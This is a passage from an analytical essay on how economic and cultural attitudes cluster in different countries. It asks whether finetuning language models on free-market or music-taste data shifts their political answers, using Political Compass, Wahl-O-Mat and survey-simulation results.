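None of the correlations for Brazil, Peru or Colombia is statistically significant. Chile and Argentina, the two countries with a clear right-left structure, are also the least traditional. In Chile, average disapproval fell from 0.91 in 1990 to 0.61 in 2011, while the correlation between sexual morality and welfare rose from −0.019 to 0.216. This fits the worldwide tendency for a right-left structure to appear where people disagree about culture. But seven countries are too few to establish the cause, and most of the change in Chile came between 2006 and 2011.

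Several recent leaders have been right-wing on both economic and social issues. Jair Bolsonaro, president of Brazil from 2019 to 2022, appointed a free-market economist trained at the University of Chicago to run economic policy and campaigned against abortion. Javier Milei, president of Argentina since December 2023, combined deep cuts in public spending with opposition to legal abortion and a ban on gender-inclusive language in official documents.

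Left-wing leaders have been less consistent. In Argentina and Uruguay, left-of-centre governments backed the laws that legalised same-sex marriage and abortion. But Ecuador's left-wing president, Rafael Correa, threatened to resign in 2013 if his party's legislators decriminalised abortion after rape. In Nicaragua, Sandinista legislators helped pass a total ban on abortion in 2006. Pedro Castillo, who won Peru's presidency in 2021 as the candidate of a Marxist party, opposed both abortion and same-sex marriage.

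A leader's programme is weak evidence of what voters think. In 2014, four years before Brazilians elected Bolsonaro, their views on sexual morality showed no significant link to their views on economics. They may have chosen him because of corruption or crime, or they may have learned to connect markets with tradition during the campaign. The surveys in the table ended too early to show whether Bolsonaro and Milei changed how the public combines these views.

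Latin America is therefore a difficult place to test whether a model follows the American bundle. If a free-market model became more opposed to abortion when asked in Spanish about Chile, the shift could reflect either American or Chilean opinion. The same questions about Ecuador or Peru would be more informative, since free-market views and opposition to abortion don't clearly go together among the public there.

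### Sub-Saharan Africa

In much of sub-Saharan Africa, people agree so widely about sexual morality that parties have little reason to compete over it. Average disapproval of abortion and homosexuality was 0.95 in Ghana and 0.90 in Rwanda in 2012, and 0.89 in Nigeria in 2011. The correlation between these views and views on welfare was −0.073 in Ghana, −0.065 in Nigeria and almost exactly zero in Rwanda.

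Ghana's parties disagree about economics without dividing over culture. The National Democratic Congress calls itself social democratic, while the New Patriotic Party stands for private property and enterprise. The New Patriotic Party dominates in Ashanti and the National Democratic Congress in Volta. In February 2024, parliament unanimously passed a bill that would imprison people for identifying as gay. A Ghanaian who follows politics closely would learn which party each region favors, but would not learn to associate a particular view of taxes with a particular view of homosexuality.

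Patronage can have a similar effect. Wegner and Cavatorta describe a theory in which voters support parties in return for jobs, money or favours. People who choose parties this way have less reason to learn a party's programme or adopt the rest of its positions. But in their own results, which draw on Afrobarometer surveys for some North African countries, Islamist supporters did share their parties' views on religion and were less likely to receive offers for their votes, so the theory needs testing country by country.

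South Africans disagree more about sexual morality, and their views on it are more clearly linked to their economic views. Average disapproval was 0.65 in 2013, and people with traditional views tended to be more left-wing on welfare (−0.145). Race and income may explain part of this link. Parliament legalised same-sex marriage in 2006 under the African National Congress, a left-wing party whose voters included many traditionalists.

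The strongest African link in Malka and colleagues' data is between views on immigration and on business ownership in Ethiopia, at −0.267 in 2007. Ethiopians who wanted to restrict foreign workers tended to favour government ownership. Ethiopia had a Marxist military government until 1991, so its pattern may have the same causes as Eastern Europe's. In Ghana, the corresponding figure was 0.022.

### Do the questions measure the same attitudes?

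All these comparisons assume that a question measures the same attitude in Santiago and Accra. A simple model shows what happens if it doesn't. Suppose a person's answer *x* depends on an underlying economic attitude θ:

x = τ + λθ + ε

Here τ is the usual level of answers in a country, λ is how strongly the question reflects the attitude, and ε is random error. If we put *x* and θ on a standard scale and the errors have nothing to do with cultural views *c*, then

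r(x, c) = λ × r(θ, c)

Suppose the true correlation between economic and cultural attitudes is −0.4 in three countries. If λ is 0.6 in the first, the survey will show a correlation of −0.24. If λ is 0.1 in the second, because most people there find the question confusing, the survey will show −0.04. If λ is −0.2 in the third, because people there understand the question in the opposite way, the survey will show +0.08. The three populations would appear to bundle their views differently even though they bundle them the same way. A difference in τ doesn't cause this problem, because adding the same amount to everyone's answers leaves the correlation unchanged.

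Answers to the cultural questions go together more reliably than answers to the economic ones. People who disapproved of abortion were significantly more likely to disapprove of homosexuality in 215 of 218 surveys. Answers to the two welfare questions had a significant positive correlation in 207 of 228 surveys, though usually a weak one. Views on business ownership were so inconsistently related to views on welfare that Malka and colleagues treated the two separately.

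As a result, the choice of economic question can change which bundle a country appears to hold, so one correlation is not always enough to identify it. In India in 2014, people with traditional views on sexual morality tended to be to the left on welfare (−0.179) but to the right on ownership (0.106). The same split appears in Lebanon in 2013 (−0.218 and 0.106) and, less strongly, in South Africa and Ecuador. People choosing high numbers whatever the subject could produce this split, but not the opposite one in Malaysia in 2012 (0.087 on welfare and −0.132 on ownership).

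History can also change which side of an issue counts as liberal. The Chinese quiz includes a statement that the state has no right to interfere in how many children people have. Pan and Xu count agreement as liberal because the Chinese government limited births for decades. An American might take a question about the state and childbirth to be about abortion. So even an accurate translation of a political test for a language model can measure a different attitude from the original.

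Fear might also distort answers in authoritarian countries. *In search of self-censorship* compares how often people skip questions about their government with how often they skip harmless ones. In many authoritarian countries, the difference was no larger than in democracies, so people there may not be hiding their views as much as outsiders assume. Self-censorship was more common where leaders faced no electoral competition, as in China. The Chinese quiz may have an advantage here, because people chose to take it and it included questions that official surveys avoid.

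### When the correlation is near zero

A correlation near zero can mean that people hold well-formed views on both dimensions and don't connect them. It can also mean that there is hardly any disagreement on one dimension. Suppose 95 per cent of a population disapproves of homosexuality and the population is evenly split on welfare. Even if every person in the liberal 5 per cent supports more welfare, the correlation can't be stronger than

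√(0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.23

in either direction. A weak correlation in Ghana is therefore less informative than the same correlation in Brazil, where views on sexual morality vary more.

Repeat surveys in China show that respondents had lasting opinions and were not answering more or less at random. Pan and Xu surveyed 55 per cent of their 2019 sample again after a month. With all the questions included, the two sets of scores for markets, nationalism, political liberalism and traditional values correlated at about 0.75. In a separate panel of Chinese students, scores correlated at 0.59 to 0.67 over a year that included the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

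Wu, who replicated the analysis, reports that 62 per cent of the 2019 sample called themselves centrists and another 17 per cent said they didn't know where they stood on a left-right scale. Researchers who asked only this question would have found almost no ideology, even though people's views on markets and nationalism are fairly closely linked.

Scores for social equality were less stable, at just over 0.50. Wu points out that they combine subjects as different as gender quotas and taxes on the wealthy, which people may judge for different reasons. The measure itself may therefore partly explain their weak link with other attitudes. Wegner and Cavatorta's results look more like real independence between economic and social views, because party supporters differed on religion and gender in the expected direction while agreeing on economics.

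If a finetuned model followed a population that keeps economic and cultural views separate, free-market training would change its economic answers but not its views on women or religion. If it followed a population that agrees about culture, it would give traditional answers on homosexuality both before and after the training. The spillover would be close to zero in both cases, so a researcher would have to look at the model's original positions as well as the shift to tell them apart.

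## Does the spillover follow the American bundle?

Free-market finetuning should move a model to the right on culture if the model follows American partisans, and to the left if it follows people like Marek. Telling these outcomes apart requires separate scores for economic and cultural views, but Graham and colleagues' main measure puts both on a single scale.

### One scale for two dimensions

The instructions for the GPT-4.1 judge list the signs of a right-leaning answer: free markets, individual responsibility, traditionalist values, national identity and deference to hierarchy. The signs of a left-leaning answer include regulation, collective solutions, multiculturalism and scepticism of tradition. Each list combines economic and cultural positions, much as the American parties do.

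A finetuned model asked how to improve schools might recommend letting parents spend public money at any school they choose, or it might recommend stricter discipline and more respect for teachers. The judge would probably score both answers as right-leaning, but only the second concerns tradition or authority. The average shift on education therefore can't show whether a model has become culturally conservative or has just applied market economics to schools.

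Other bundles are also hard to see on this scale. If Marek called for lower taxes and legal abortion in one answer, the first would lower his score and the second would raise it, so he would end up near the middle. A Law and Justice supporter who wanted child benefits and an abortion ban would end up there too. A model that had moved towards either of them could appear to have become neutral.

Changing the judge doesn't solve this problem, because the three other judges worked from the same instructions.

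### Choosing between two answers

Graham and colleagues wrote 159 forced-choice questions, each with a right-coded and a left-coded answer. The model replied with a single letter, so the test needs no judge. They then asked six language models from six companies to label the answers without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals in 92 per cent of 3,107 judgements, which also covered the music training answers.

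The researchers acknowledge that this shows the association is common in models' training text, but not how often people would agree. Models that had all learned American political labels would agree with one another even where a Polish reader would not. The options can also mix the two dimensions. One climate question sets "gradual, market-based solutions" against "radical immediate action", so a model could pick the answer coded as right-wing for purely economic reasons.

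Some of the questions, such as those on relationships and moral principles, are further from economics. On relationships, the baseline and the balanced control both picked the left-coded answer 62 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the free-market model, so the balanced control accounts for none of the shift. On moral principles, the baseline picked the left-coded answer 72 per cent of the time, the balanced control 47 per cent and the free-market model 35 per cent, so about two thirds of the shift occurred without any free-market argument.

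The order of the options complicates these results. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the free-market model changed its majority choice on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 18 per cent for the baseline. A model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50 per cent on any subject after averaging both orders. The free-market model's 51 per cent on criminal justice may therefore partly reflect weaker preferences rather than a new preference for harsh sentences.

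The version trained on free-market answers in a chat assistant's style is better evidence because it changed its choice less often, on 23 per cent of questions. It picked the left-coded answer 35 per cent of the time on criminal justice and 33 per cent of the time overall. Its balanced control picked that answer 66 per cent of the time overall. This version shifted less than the academic one when GPT-4.1 judged the answers, but more on the forced-choice test, so whether an academic tone strengthens spillover depends on the measure.

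Another set of forced choices involved physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork. Over 160 questions, the baseline chose right, clockwise, starboard or east 47 per cent of the time. The figure was 54 per cent for the academic free-market model and 42 per cent for the interventionist one, though neither changed its preference between east and west. Graham and colleagues suggest that the shift may reflect a shallow association between words. If so, finetuning may have strengthened a general association with the word "right", which could also lead the model to favour whatever English-language writers commonly call right-wing. Graham and colleagues report no balanced control for this test.

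### Guns, families and American partisans

Graham and colleagues also compared the probability that each model gave to every option in OpinionsQA with the answers of Democrats and Republicans. Santurkar and colleagues built this set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions in 2023 from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

For a group *G*, they calculated

Rep(G) = 1 − average distance between the model's answers and G's answers

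The distance measures how far along the scale one set of answers would have to move to match the other. Suppose a question has two options, and 60 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans choose the first. A model that chooses the first option with 90 per cent probability is 0.3 from Democrats and 0.6 from Republicans. Its score is Rep(Democrats) − Rep(Republicans), or 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A positive score means the model is closer to Democrats.

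Over all the questions, the academic free-market model scored 0.008, down from the baseline's 0.047. The balanced control scored 0.034, so about a third of the drop was not specific to free-market answers. In the chat-style versions, the balanced control scored 0.046, almost the same as the baseline, and the free-market model scored −0.002.

Neither free-market model came to match a typical Republican. The academic version moved closer to Republicans but stayed as close to Democrats as the baseline was, which left it about equally close to both. The country-music model moved much further from Democrats and slightly closer to Republicans, which gave it a score of −0.058.

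The table shows the scores on some of the topics for the academic economics models and the two music models.

| Questions about | Free-market | Interventionist | Country music | Pop, indie and hip-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns (2020) | −0.03 | +0.21 | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| Guns (2017) | −0.02 | +0.09 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| Economic inequality | 0.00 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Family and relationships | −0.03 | +0.10 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
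| Sexual harassment | +0.06 | +0.14 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Climate and environment | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Race in America | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.02 |

The gun questions are the most direct test of the American account. On the 2020 set, the free-market and interventionist models are 0.24 apart on gun questions, compared with 0.14 on economic inequality. This is some of the best evidence that economics training also shifts models toward American party positions.

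There are several reasons to be cautious about the gap on guns. Graham and colleagues don't give the baseline's or the balanced control's score on each topic, so most of the gap could come from the interventionist model moving left. The score also can't exceed the distance between the two parties' answers. In the two-option example, that limit is 0.3, however extreme the model becomes. If the parties are further apart on guns than on inequality, the same change in a model's outlook will produce a larger gap on guns. On the 2017 gun questions, the models are only 0.11 apart.

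None of the fifteen sets of questions is about immigration, an issue on which Marek would disagree with many American conservatives. When the researchers asked the academic free-market model what it thought of immigrants, one reply stressed lower wages for native workers and the cost of benefits. Free-market economists often favour more immigration, so this sounds more like an American conservative than like Marek. But this model and the one finetuned on a snobbish classical-music lover's opinions both claimed, in identical words, that "the fiscal impact of immigration remains negative for several decades". The claim may therefore come as much from writing in the voice of a contrarian professor as from economics.

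The researchers chose those replies as examples of extreme output. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, with five runs per prompt, average extremity was 0.14 in the baseline, 0.29 in the balanced control and 0.40 in the free-market model. In another set of results, with three runs per prompt, the control and the free-market model both scored 0.28. So a startling answer from the free-market model is weak evidence about the effect of free-market training unless the balanced control would have answered differently.

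### The Political Compass and the spillover slope

The Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, scores economic and social views separately. It asks people how far they agree with 62 statements and places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Both axes run from −10 to +10.

Graham and colleagues presented each statement with its four possible answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities. They then submitted the most likely answer for each of the 62 statements to the test's website for scoring.

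These results make it possible to calculate a spillover slope, which is a model's shift on the cultural dimension divided by its shift on the economic dimension:

spillover slope = (social score after − social score before) / (economic score after − economic score before)

A slope of 1 means that the model moved equally far on both axes, and a slope of zero means that its cultural position stayed the same. A positive slope matches a right-left structure and a negative slope a protection-freedom structure. For the chat-style free-market model, the calculation is

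(−5.95 + 8.10) / (1.38 + 8.38) = 2.15 / 9.76 ≈ 0.22

The next table applies this to the other models. Graham and colleagues published the positions, from which the shifts and slopes follow.

| Model | Economic position | Social position | Economic shift | Social shift | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −8.38 | −8.10 | | | |
| Free-market (academic) | −4.00 | −6.62 | +4.38 | +1.48 | 0.34 |
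| Free-market (chat style) | +1.38 | −5.95 | +9.76 | +2.15 | 0.22 |
| Balanced control (academic) | −3.50 | −5.74 | +4.88 | +2.36 | 0.48 |
| Country music | +3.38 | +6.10 | +11.76 | +14.20 | 1.21 |
| Interventionist (academic) | −10.00 | −9.49 | −1.62 | −1.39 | 0.86 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | −9.63 | −8.82 | −1.25 | −0.72 | 0.58 |

The chat-style free-market model crossed the economic midpoint but stayed well on the libertarian side of the social axis, in Marek's part of the chart. Only the country-music model reached Carol's part, where free-market views go with socially authoritarian ones, and it moved further on the social axis than on the economic one.

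The academic free-market model moved right on economics and a third as far on culture, but the balanced control moved further on both axes. Compared with the control, the free-market model is 0.50 points further left on economics and 0.88 points more libertarian. On this test, then, the free-market content of the academic answers produced no rightward shift.

The chat-style model moved 4.88 points further right on economics than the academic control, while its social position was 0.21 points more libertarian, which suggests a slope of about zero. But the two models were trained on answers in different styles, and there is no Political Compass result for the chat-style balanced control. The chat-style free-market and interventionist models share a style, and they are 10.13 points apart on economics and 2.20 on the social axis, which again gives a slope of 0.22. The evidence fits a weak link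 between economics and culture, or none, and is hard to reconcile with a complete American conservative package.

The slopes for the left-trained models mean very little. The baseline was already so far left that it could move only another 1.62 points on economics, and the academic interventionist model moved exactly that far, to the end of the scale. The slope is divided by this economic shift, so when the shift is this small, a few changed answers can greatly alter the result. All the figures come from single finetuning runs, without confidence intervals. The test is also unstable because it records only the most likely answer. A rise in the probability of "agree" from 49 to 51 per cent may change the recorded answer completely, while a rise from 55 to 90 per cent changes nothing.

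The Political Compass's social axis may measure cultural progressivism more than attitudes to authority. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared models' positions on the Political Compass and two similar questionnaires. The social axis had almost no correlation with another test's measure of authority (0.03), but it correlated with that test's measure of cultural progressivism (0.72 in the main results, 0.64 in the abstract). This makes the axis more useful here, because the question is whether economics training shifts cultural views.

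### Can a questionnaire measure a model's politics?

Political scientists have good reasons to distrust the Political Compass. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Only a Little to the Left* that the test's makers provide little documentation of how they developed it or tested its statements. Some statements are loaded, and one is that "astrology accurately explains many things". Faulborn and colleagues also found that the test exaggerated the political bias of some models, including GPT-3.5.

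Asking models to take the test creates further problems. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues showed that models could change their answers when forced to pick one of its options, or when the researchers slightly reworded the instructions. A person who opposes the death penalty would normally still oppose it in either case.

Finetuning on politically neutral text can also move the scores. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, finetuned four small open models on four datasets of political text and four of neutral material such as film reviews. Neutral training significantly changed the social score in 15 of 16 cases, and political training did so in 13. Each kind of training changed the economic score in 11 of 16 cases.

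This seems to undermine any conclusions drawn from the Political Compass, but the direction of the changes was less uniform. In Llama 3, 28 per cent of the changed answers moved left after neutral conversations, compared with 74 per cent after political ones. Kamal and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models. Like Terry's sports experiment, their results show the need to compare models whose training data differs only in its politics.

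The two music models nearly meet this requirement. They learned from answers to the same questions, in similarly casual language, and ended 13 points apart on the economic axis and 15 on the social axis. The general side effects of finetuning can't easily explain these gaps, because they should have affected both models alike. By contrast, the academic free-market model and its balanced control are less than a point apart on both axes.

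More recent evidence makes the questionnaires look steadier. Sakhawat and colleagues gave seven newer models the same tests with ten wordings of the instructions. On the Political Compass, differences between models accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in economic scores and 95 per cent in social scores, while the wording accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in either.

These percentages are more compatible with the earlier findings than they seem, because the share of variation due to wording depends on how different the models are. If two models are 10 points apart and a new wording moves each by half a point, wording looks unimportant. But half a point is as large as the economic gap between the academic free-market model and its control. Graham and colleagues averaged over the order of the options but report no comparison of different instructions, so we can't tell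 whether a gap that small would remain if the wording changed.

Even a stable questionnaire score may not predict a model's behaviour elsewhere. When Sakhawat and colleagues asked 26 models to judge the political slant of 1,063 news articles, the models' questionnaire scores did not significantly predict their mistakes. However, the finetuning results don't depend on a single questionnaire. The country-music model also moved right in its written answers and forced choices, and towards Republicans on the Pew questions.

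### A correlation across people and a shift in one model

A model's spillover slope is not directly comparable to a country's survey correlation, although the slope of 0.22 looks close to the American correlation of 0.17 between views on sexual morality and welfare. The correlation measures what Converse called static constraint, or which views people hold together, while the slope is closer to his dynamic constraint, or how changing one view changes another.

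The two can differ completely. In one imaginary country, churches teach both free enterprise and traditional morality. Put religiosity *z*, economic views *e* and cultural views *c* on standard scales, and suppose that

e = 0.6z + other influences

c = 0.7z + other influences

If the other influences are unrelated, the survey correlation between *e* and *c* is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. But suppose an economist persuades some of these people to support lower taxes. Their religiosity and their views on abortion haven't changed, so the spillover slope is zero despite the correlation.

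The survey correlation would be a better benchmark if finetuning made the model answer like the kind of person most likely to have written the training examples. If we knew only someone's economic views and assumed a straight-line relationship, our best guess about their cultural views would be

ĉ = c̄ + r × (s_c / s_e) × (e − ē)

where *s_c* and *s_e* measure how widely people's cultural and economic views vary. On this assumption, the spillover slope should equal the correlation multiplied by the ratio of those two spreads. With equal spreads, the American figure of 0.17 would predict a slope of 0.17, or about 0.37 after correcting for random error in the answers.

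Both free-market slopes, 0.22 and 0.34, fall between those values, but so would many other results. For a closer comparison, we would need to know how widely Americans' scores vary on the Political Compass. The balanced control also had a slope of 0.48, so much of the movement may be unrelated to free-market views. The correlation of 0.41 among Finnish election candidates would fit about as well.

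The measure that Faulborn and colleagues developed would allow a closer comparison. It uses political statements from the World Values Survey, the source of the country correlations, alongside those from the Political Compass, and scores economic and cultural statements separately. For each side of politics *d*, they calculate

Bias(d) = share of answers agreeing with d − share disagreeing with d

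The final score is (Bias(right) − Bias(left)) / 2, so it runs from −1 on the left to +1 on the right. For example, a model that agrees with 60 per cent of right-wing cultural statements and disagrees with 30 per cent has a Bias(right) of 0.3. If it also agrees with 40 per cent of left-wing cultural statements and disagrees with 50 per cent, its Bias(left) is −0.1, and its cultural score is (0.3 − (−0.1)) / 2 = 0.2.

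Faulborn and colleagues put each statement to a model in 30 ways, including versions with the opposite political meaning. A model that agrees with both a statement and its opposite is not counted as holding a view. If researchers finetuned several copies of a model on each economics dataset and scored them this way, they could calculate the spillover slope from the survey's own questions alone and give it a margin of error.

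### A German voting test

Graham and colleagues tested the models outside the American party system with the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The guide asks users about 38 policy proposals and compares their answers with the parties' published positions. The test used the edition for the 2021 federal election and presented the proposals in German.

A model earns two points for taking the same position as a party, one point if exactly one of them is neutral, and no points otherwise. The researchers weighted the points by the model's probabilities. If a party supports a proposal and the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to agreement, 20 per cent to neutrality and 10 per cent to disagreement, it earns 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6 points. The table shows each model's total as a percentage of the maximum.

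| Model | The Left | Greens | Social Democrats | CDU/CSU | FDP | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.7 | 37.1 | 48.9 | 24.2 |
| Balanced control (academic) | 68.9 | 77.8 | 66.4 | 47.6 | 54.9 | 34.1 |
| Free-market (academic) | 65.9 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 63.2 | 33.7 |
| Free-market (chat style) | 44.4 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 62.0 | 76.6 | 49.7 |
| Country music | 10.0 | 17.8 | 33.5 | 74.2 | 65.2 | 88.8 |

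The chat-style free-market model was closest to the Free Democratic Party (FDP), which combines free markets with social liberalism. It was further from the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU), the main centre-right parties, and further still from Alternative for Germany (AfD), a nationalist party that opposes immigration. The country-music model was closest to the AfD.

The FDP result is less decisive than it looks, because the baseline already agreed more with the FDP and this explains most of its lead. Compared with the baseline, the chat-style model's agreement rose by similar amounts for all three parties, with increases of 28 percentage points for the FDP, 25 for the CDU/CSU and 26 for the AfD.

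The academic models allow a better comparison because they include a balanced control. The free-market model agreed with the FDP 8.3 points more than the control did. It agreed with the CDU/CSU 0.4 points more and with the AfD 0.4 points less. So the free-market content moved the model towards Germany's free-market liberals but barely changed its agreement with the culturally conservative parties. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they fit the Political Compass results.

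This fits poorly with the idea that models follow American partisans whatever the training data. If they did, free-market training should have brought Republican views on immigration and the family into the model's German answers too, and moved it further towards the CDU/CSU or the AfD than the balanced answers did. The country-music result fits the idea much better, because training on the tastes of an imagined American conservative led the model to agree with a nationalist party on German policy, in German.

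The account based on politically engaged people in rich democracies doesn't do much better. It predicts a move towards the CDU/CSU and little movement on guns, but guns were the issue on which the free-market and interventionist models ended furthest apart.

If ideas link economics to other issues, the spillover depends largely on which idea the model has picked up. Marek's principle, that the state should leave people alone, leads naturally to the FDP. But Marek wants shorter prison sentences, whereas free-market training made the model less likely to choose left-coded answers on crime. Carol's principle of personal responsibility fits that shift better.

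Adorno's psychological theory predicts a move towards cultural conservatism, but the German comparison with the control doesn't show one. The protection-seeking theory predicts a move away from cultural conservatism. The academic free-market model ended up more libertarian than its control on the Political Compass, but it was also slightly further left on economics, so its result doesn't support the protection-seeking theory.

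A bundle specific to Germany could also explain the FDP result, since Germans who favoured free markets in welfare tended to be slightly more liberal on sexual morality in the 2013 survey. But the Political Compass suggests a similarly weak link between economics and culture, so we need not assume that the model changed its bundle with the language.

In a conference presentation, Graham and colleagues suggest that the models adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, which would also fit the mixed classical-music results. Only some of these personas would be American partisans. An academic free-market economist might vote for the FDP, for example, while a country fan who dislikes "filthy" lyrics might have much more in common with an AfD voter.

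### Politics outside the West

One of the ten ideological categories in the main test covers non-Western politics. In this category, the academic free-market model shifted by −0.23, the interventionist model by +0.20, and the balanced control by only −0.04. The chat-style models shifted by −0.11 and +0.19, and the models finetuned on business finance by −0.21 and +0.14. Economics training therefore changes what GPT-4.1 writes on non-Western politics by about as much as it changes what it writes in the average category.

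This looks like an American bundle applied everywhere, but that can't be confirmed because the judge used a single scale. A model that favoured privatisation in India would count as right-leaning even if its views on caste and religion had not changed. Graham and colleagues also report one average for the whole category, which may mix countries where support for free markets goes with liberal cultural views and countries where it goes with traditional ones.

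The smaller model, Gemma-3, gives a different result. On non-Western politics, its free-market version shifted by −0.05, the same as its balanced control, while the interventionist version shifted by +0.14. On a separate set of questions about Chinese politics, the free-market version again shifted by −0.05 and the control by −0.03, but the interventionist version shifted by only +0.01. So Gemma's leftward spillover, which was fairly strong on most subjects, nearly disappeared on China.

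Gemma may have learned few associations between economic theory and Chinese politics, or it may give cautious answers on the subject however it is trained. But the judge's scoring could also have hidden a real shift. Chinese people who want more state control of the economy tend to be more nationalistic. If interventionist training had moved Gemma towards that bundle of views, its support for regulation would have raised its score and its nationalism would have lowered it, so the average could have stayed near zero even as the answers changed. Scoring views on markets and nationalism separately would show whether this happened.

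Language could also alter the results, and only one of these tests, the German voting guide, is not in English. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov gave seven open models the Political Compass test in fourteen languages and found significant differences between languages. *AI Bias*, a working paper using 260 World Values Survey questions, found larger differences between languages than between models. The effects of liberal and conservative framings in the prompt also varied sharply by language. A free-market model's answers in German are therefore a poor guide to its answers in Polish or Chinese.

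## Can models reproduce another country's bundle when asked?

Spillover measures how a model's answers move when nobody has asked it to speak for a particular country. The model may have learned that many Polish opponents of abortion want a generous welfare state, and still give American-looking answers after free-market finetuning. In that case the American pattern would be a default that a better prompt might change. If the model can't produce the Polish pattern even when asked, a better prompt won't help much.

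Researchers can test this with persona prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a particular person, such as a Polish pensioner who goes to Mass every week. They describe each respondent from a real survey to the model, collect its answers to the survey questions, and compare the simulated population with the real one. Most studies compare average answers, but a bundle consists of links between answers, so testing for one requires comparing correlations.

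A model simulating Poles can err by tying their economic and cultural views together too tightly, linking those views in the wrong direction, or giving nearly every Pole the same supposedly Polish answers.

### Comparing two sets of correlations

For every pair of survey questions, researchers calculate the correlation across respondents and put the results in a grid called a correlation matrix. They make a second grid from the simulated answers and measure how far apart the two are. A common measure adds up the squared differences over all pairs of questions:

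distance = √Σ(r_simulated − r_survey)²

Other studies correlate the numbers in one grid with the matching numbers in the other, or compare the average strength of the correlations and ignore their signs. The next table shows why these measures can mislead, using invented figures for a country with a protection-freedom structure. Right-wing answers are scored high.

| Pair of attitudes | Survey | Simulation A | Simulation B |
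|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare and abortion | −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Welfare and immigration | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Abortion and immigration | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Simulation A adds 0.4 to every survey figure, and Simulation B multiplies every figure by three, so both lists correlate perfectly with the survey's. Simulation A has the smaller distance (0.69 against 0.75), and its average strength is twice the survey's, while Simulation B's is three times. Yet Simulation A reverses both links between economics and culture, while Simulation B keeps their direction and exaggerates them. To find out whether a model can reproduce a protection-freedom structure, researchers have to check the signs of particular correlations.

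### Simulated Americans are too consistent

The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated the respondents to three American surveys. They told each model a respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, then asked it the survey questions. One covers policy on climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and another federal spending. The third, the 2024 General Social Survey, includes questions on redistribution, crime, guns, abortion and sexual morality.

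The table gives each result for the simulated respondents as a multiple of the result for real ones, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Variation explained by party | Spread of answers within a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, policy | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, spending | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
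| Gemma-4-26B, policy | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-4-26B, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-26B, spending | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, policy | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

In every case, the simulated Americans' opinions are tied much more closely to one another and to their party than real Americans' opinions are. Converse called this kind of connection constraint. GPT-6.1-Sol, the OpenAI model in the test, gave the most extreme results on every measure. Part of the difference may come from the format, because GPT-6.1-Sol answered all of a simulated person's questions in a single reply and could match its answers to one another, while the two smaller models answered each question separately.

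The General Social Survey is the most relevant of the three because it covers both redistribution and sexual morality. But the figures average over all pairs of subjects and ignore signs, so they don't isolate the link between economics and culture.

Excess constraint may help explain why GPT-4.1's spillover was much stronger than the links between real people's opinions. The comparison is indirect because Bang and colleagues named each person's party in the prompt, while the economics datasets did not mention parties.

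### Why randomness does not loosen a bundle

Bang and colleagues tried three ways to make the simulated people less predictable. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. They also told the model that real people hold mixed views, and gave each persona a life story. They found that these changes weakened the correlations mainly by making each persona answer more randomly.

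Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is the correction for careless survey answers in reverse. Suppose the personas' stable views on tax and abortion correlate at 0.6, and real people's answers correlate at 0.3. Adding noise until both reliabilities fall to 0.5 lowers the personas' correlation to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which matches the survey. But the personas now give inconsistent answers from one interview to the next, and their underlying views are as tightly bundled as before.

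Real respondents to the policy survey switched sides on an issue in only 8.1 per cent of cases when researchers asked them again ten days later. Qwen's personas switched in 15 to 18 per cent of cases under the remedies. Their reliability, meaning the correlation between answers to the same question on two occasions, was 33 to 59 per cent of the human level. When Bang and colleagues forced these personas to answer consistently, most of the improvement in their correlations disappeared.

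Noise also can't correct a wrong sign. It can shrink a right-left structure towards zero but can't turn it into a protection-freedom structure.

Bang and colleagues had more success when they gave personas lasting individual differences. Each persona had a level of political engagement, a set of values, and some issues on which it was more liberal or more conservative than its party. Less engaged personas departed from the party line more often. On the policy survey, this brought Qwen's correlations between issues down to 1.10 times the human level, with reliability at 95 per cent of the human level. For plain personas with similar reliability, the correlations were 1.66 times the human level.

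This method weakens the links between views in a bundle but doesn't replace them with another country's. It picks each persona's departures from the party line at random, so they don't reflect which views Poles or Ethiopians tend to combine. Bang and colleagues note that all their data comes from American surveys in English, and that they haven't tested the method in multiparty systems.

### Predicting one attitude from another

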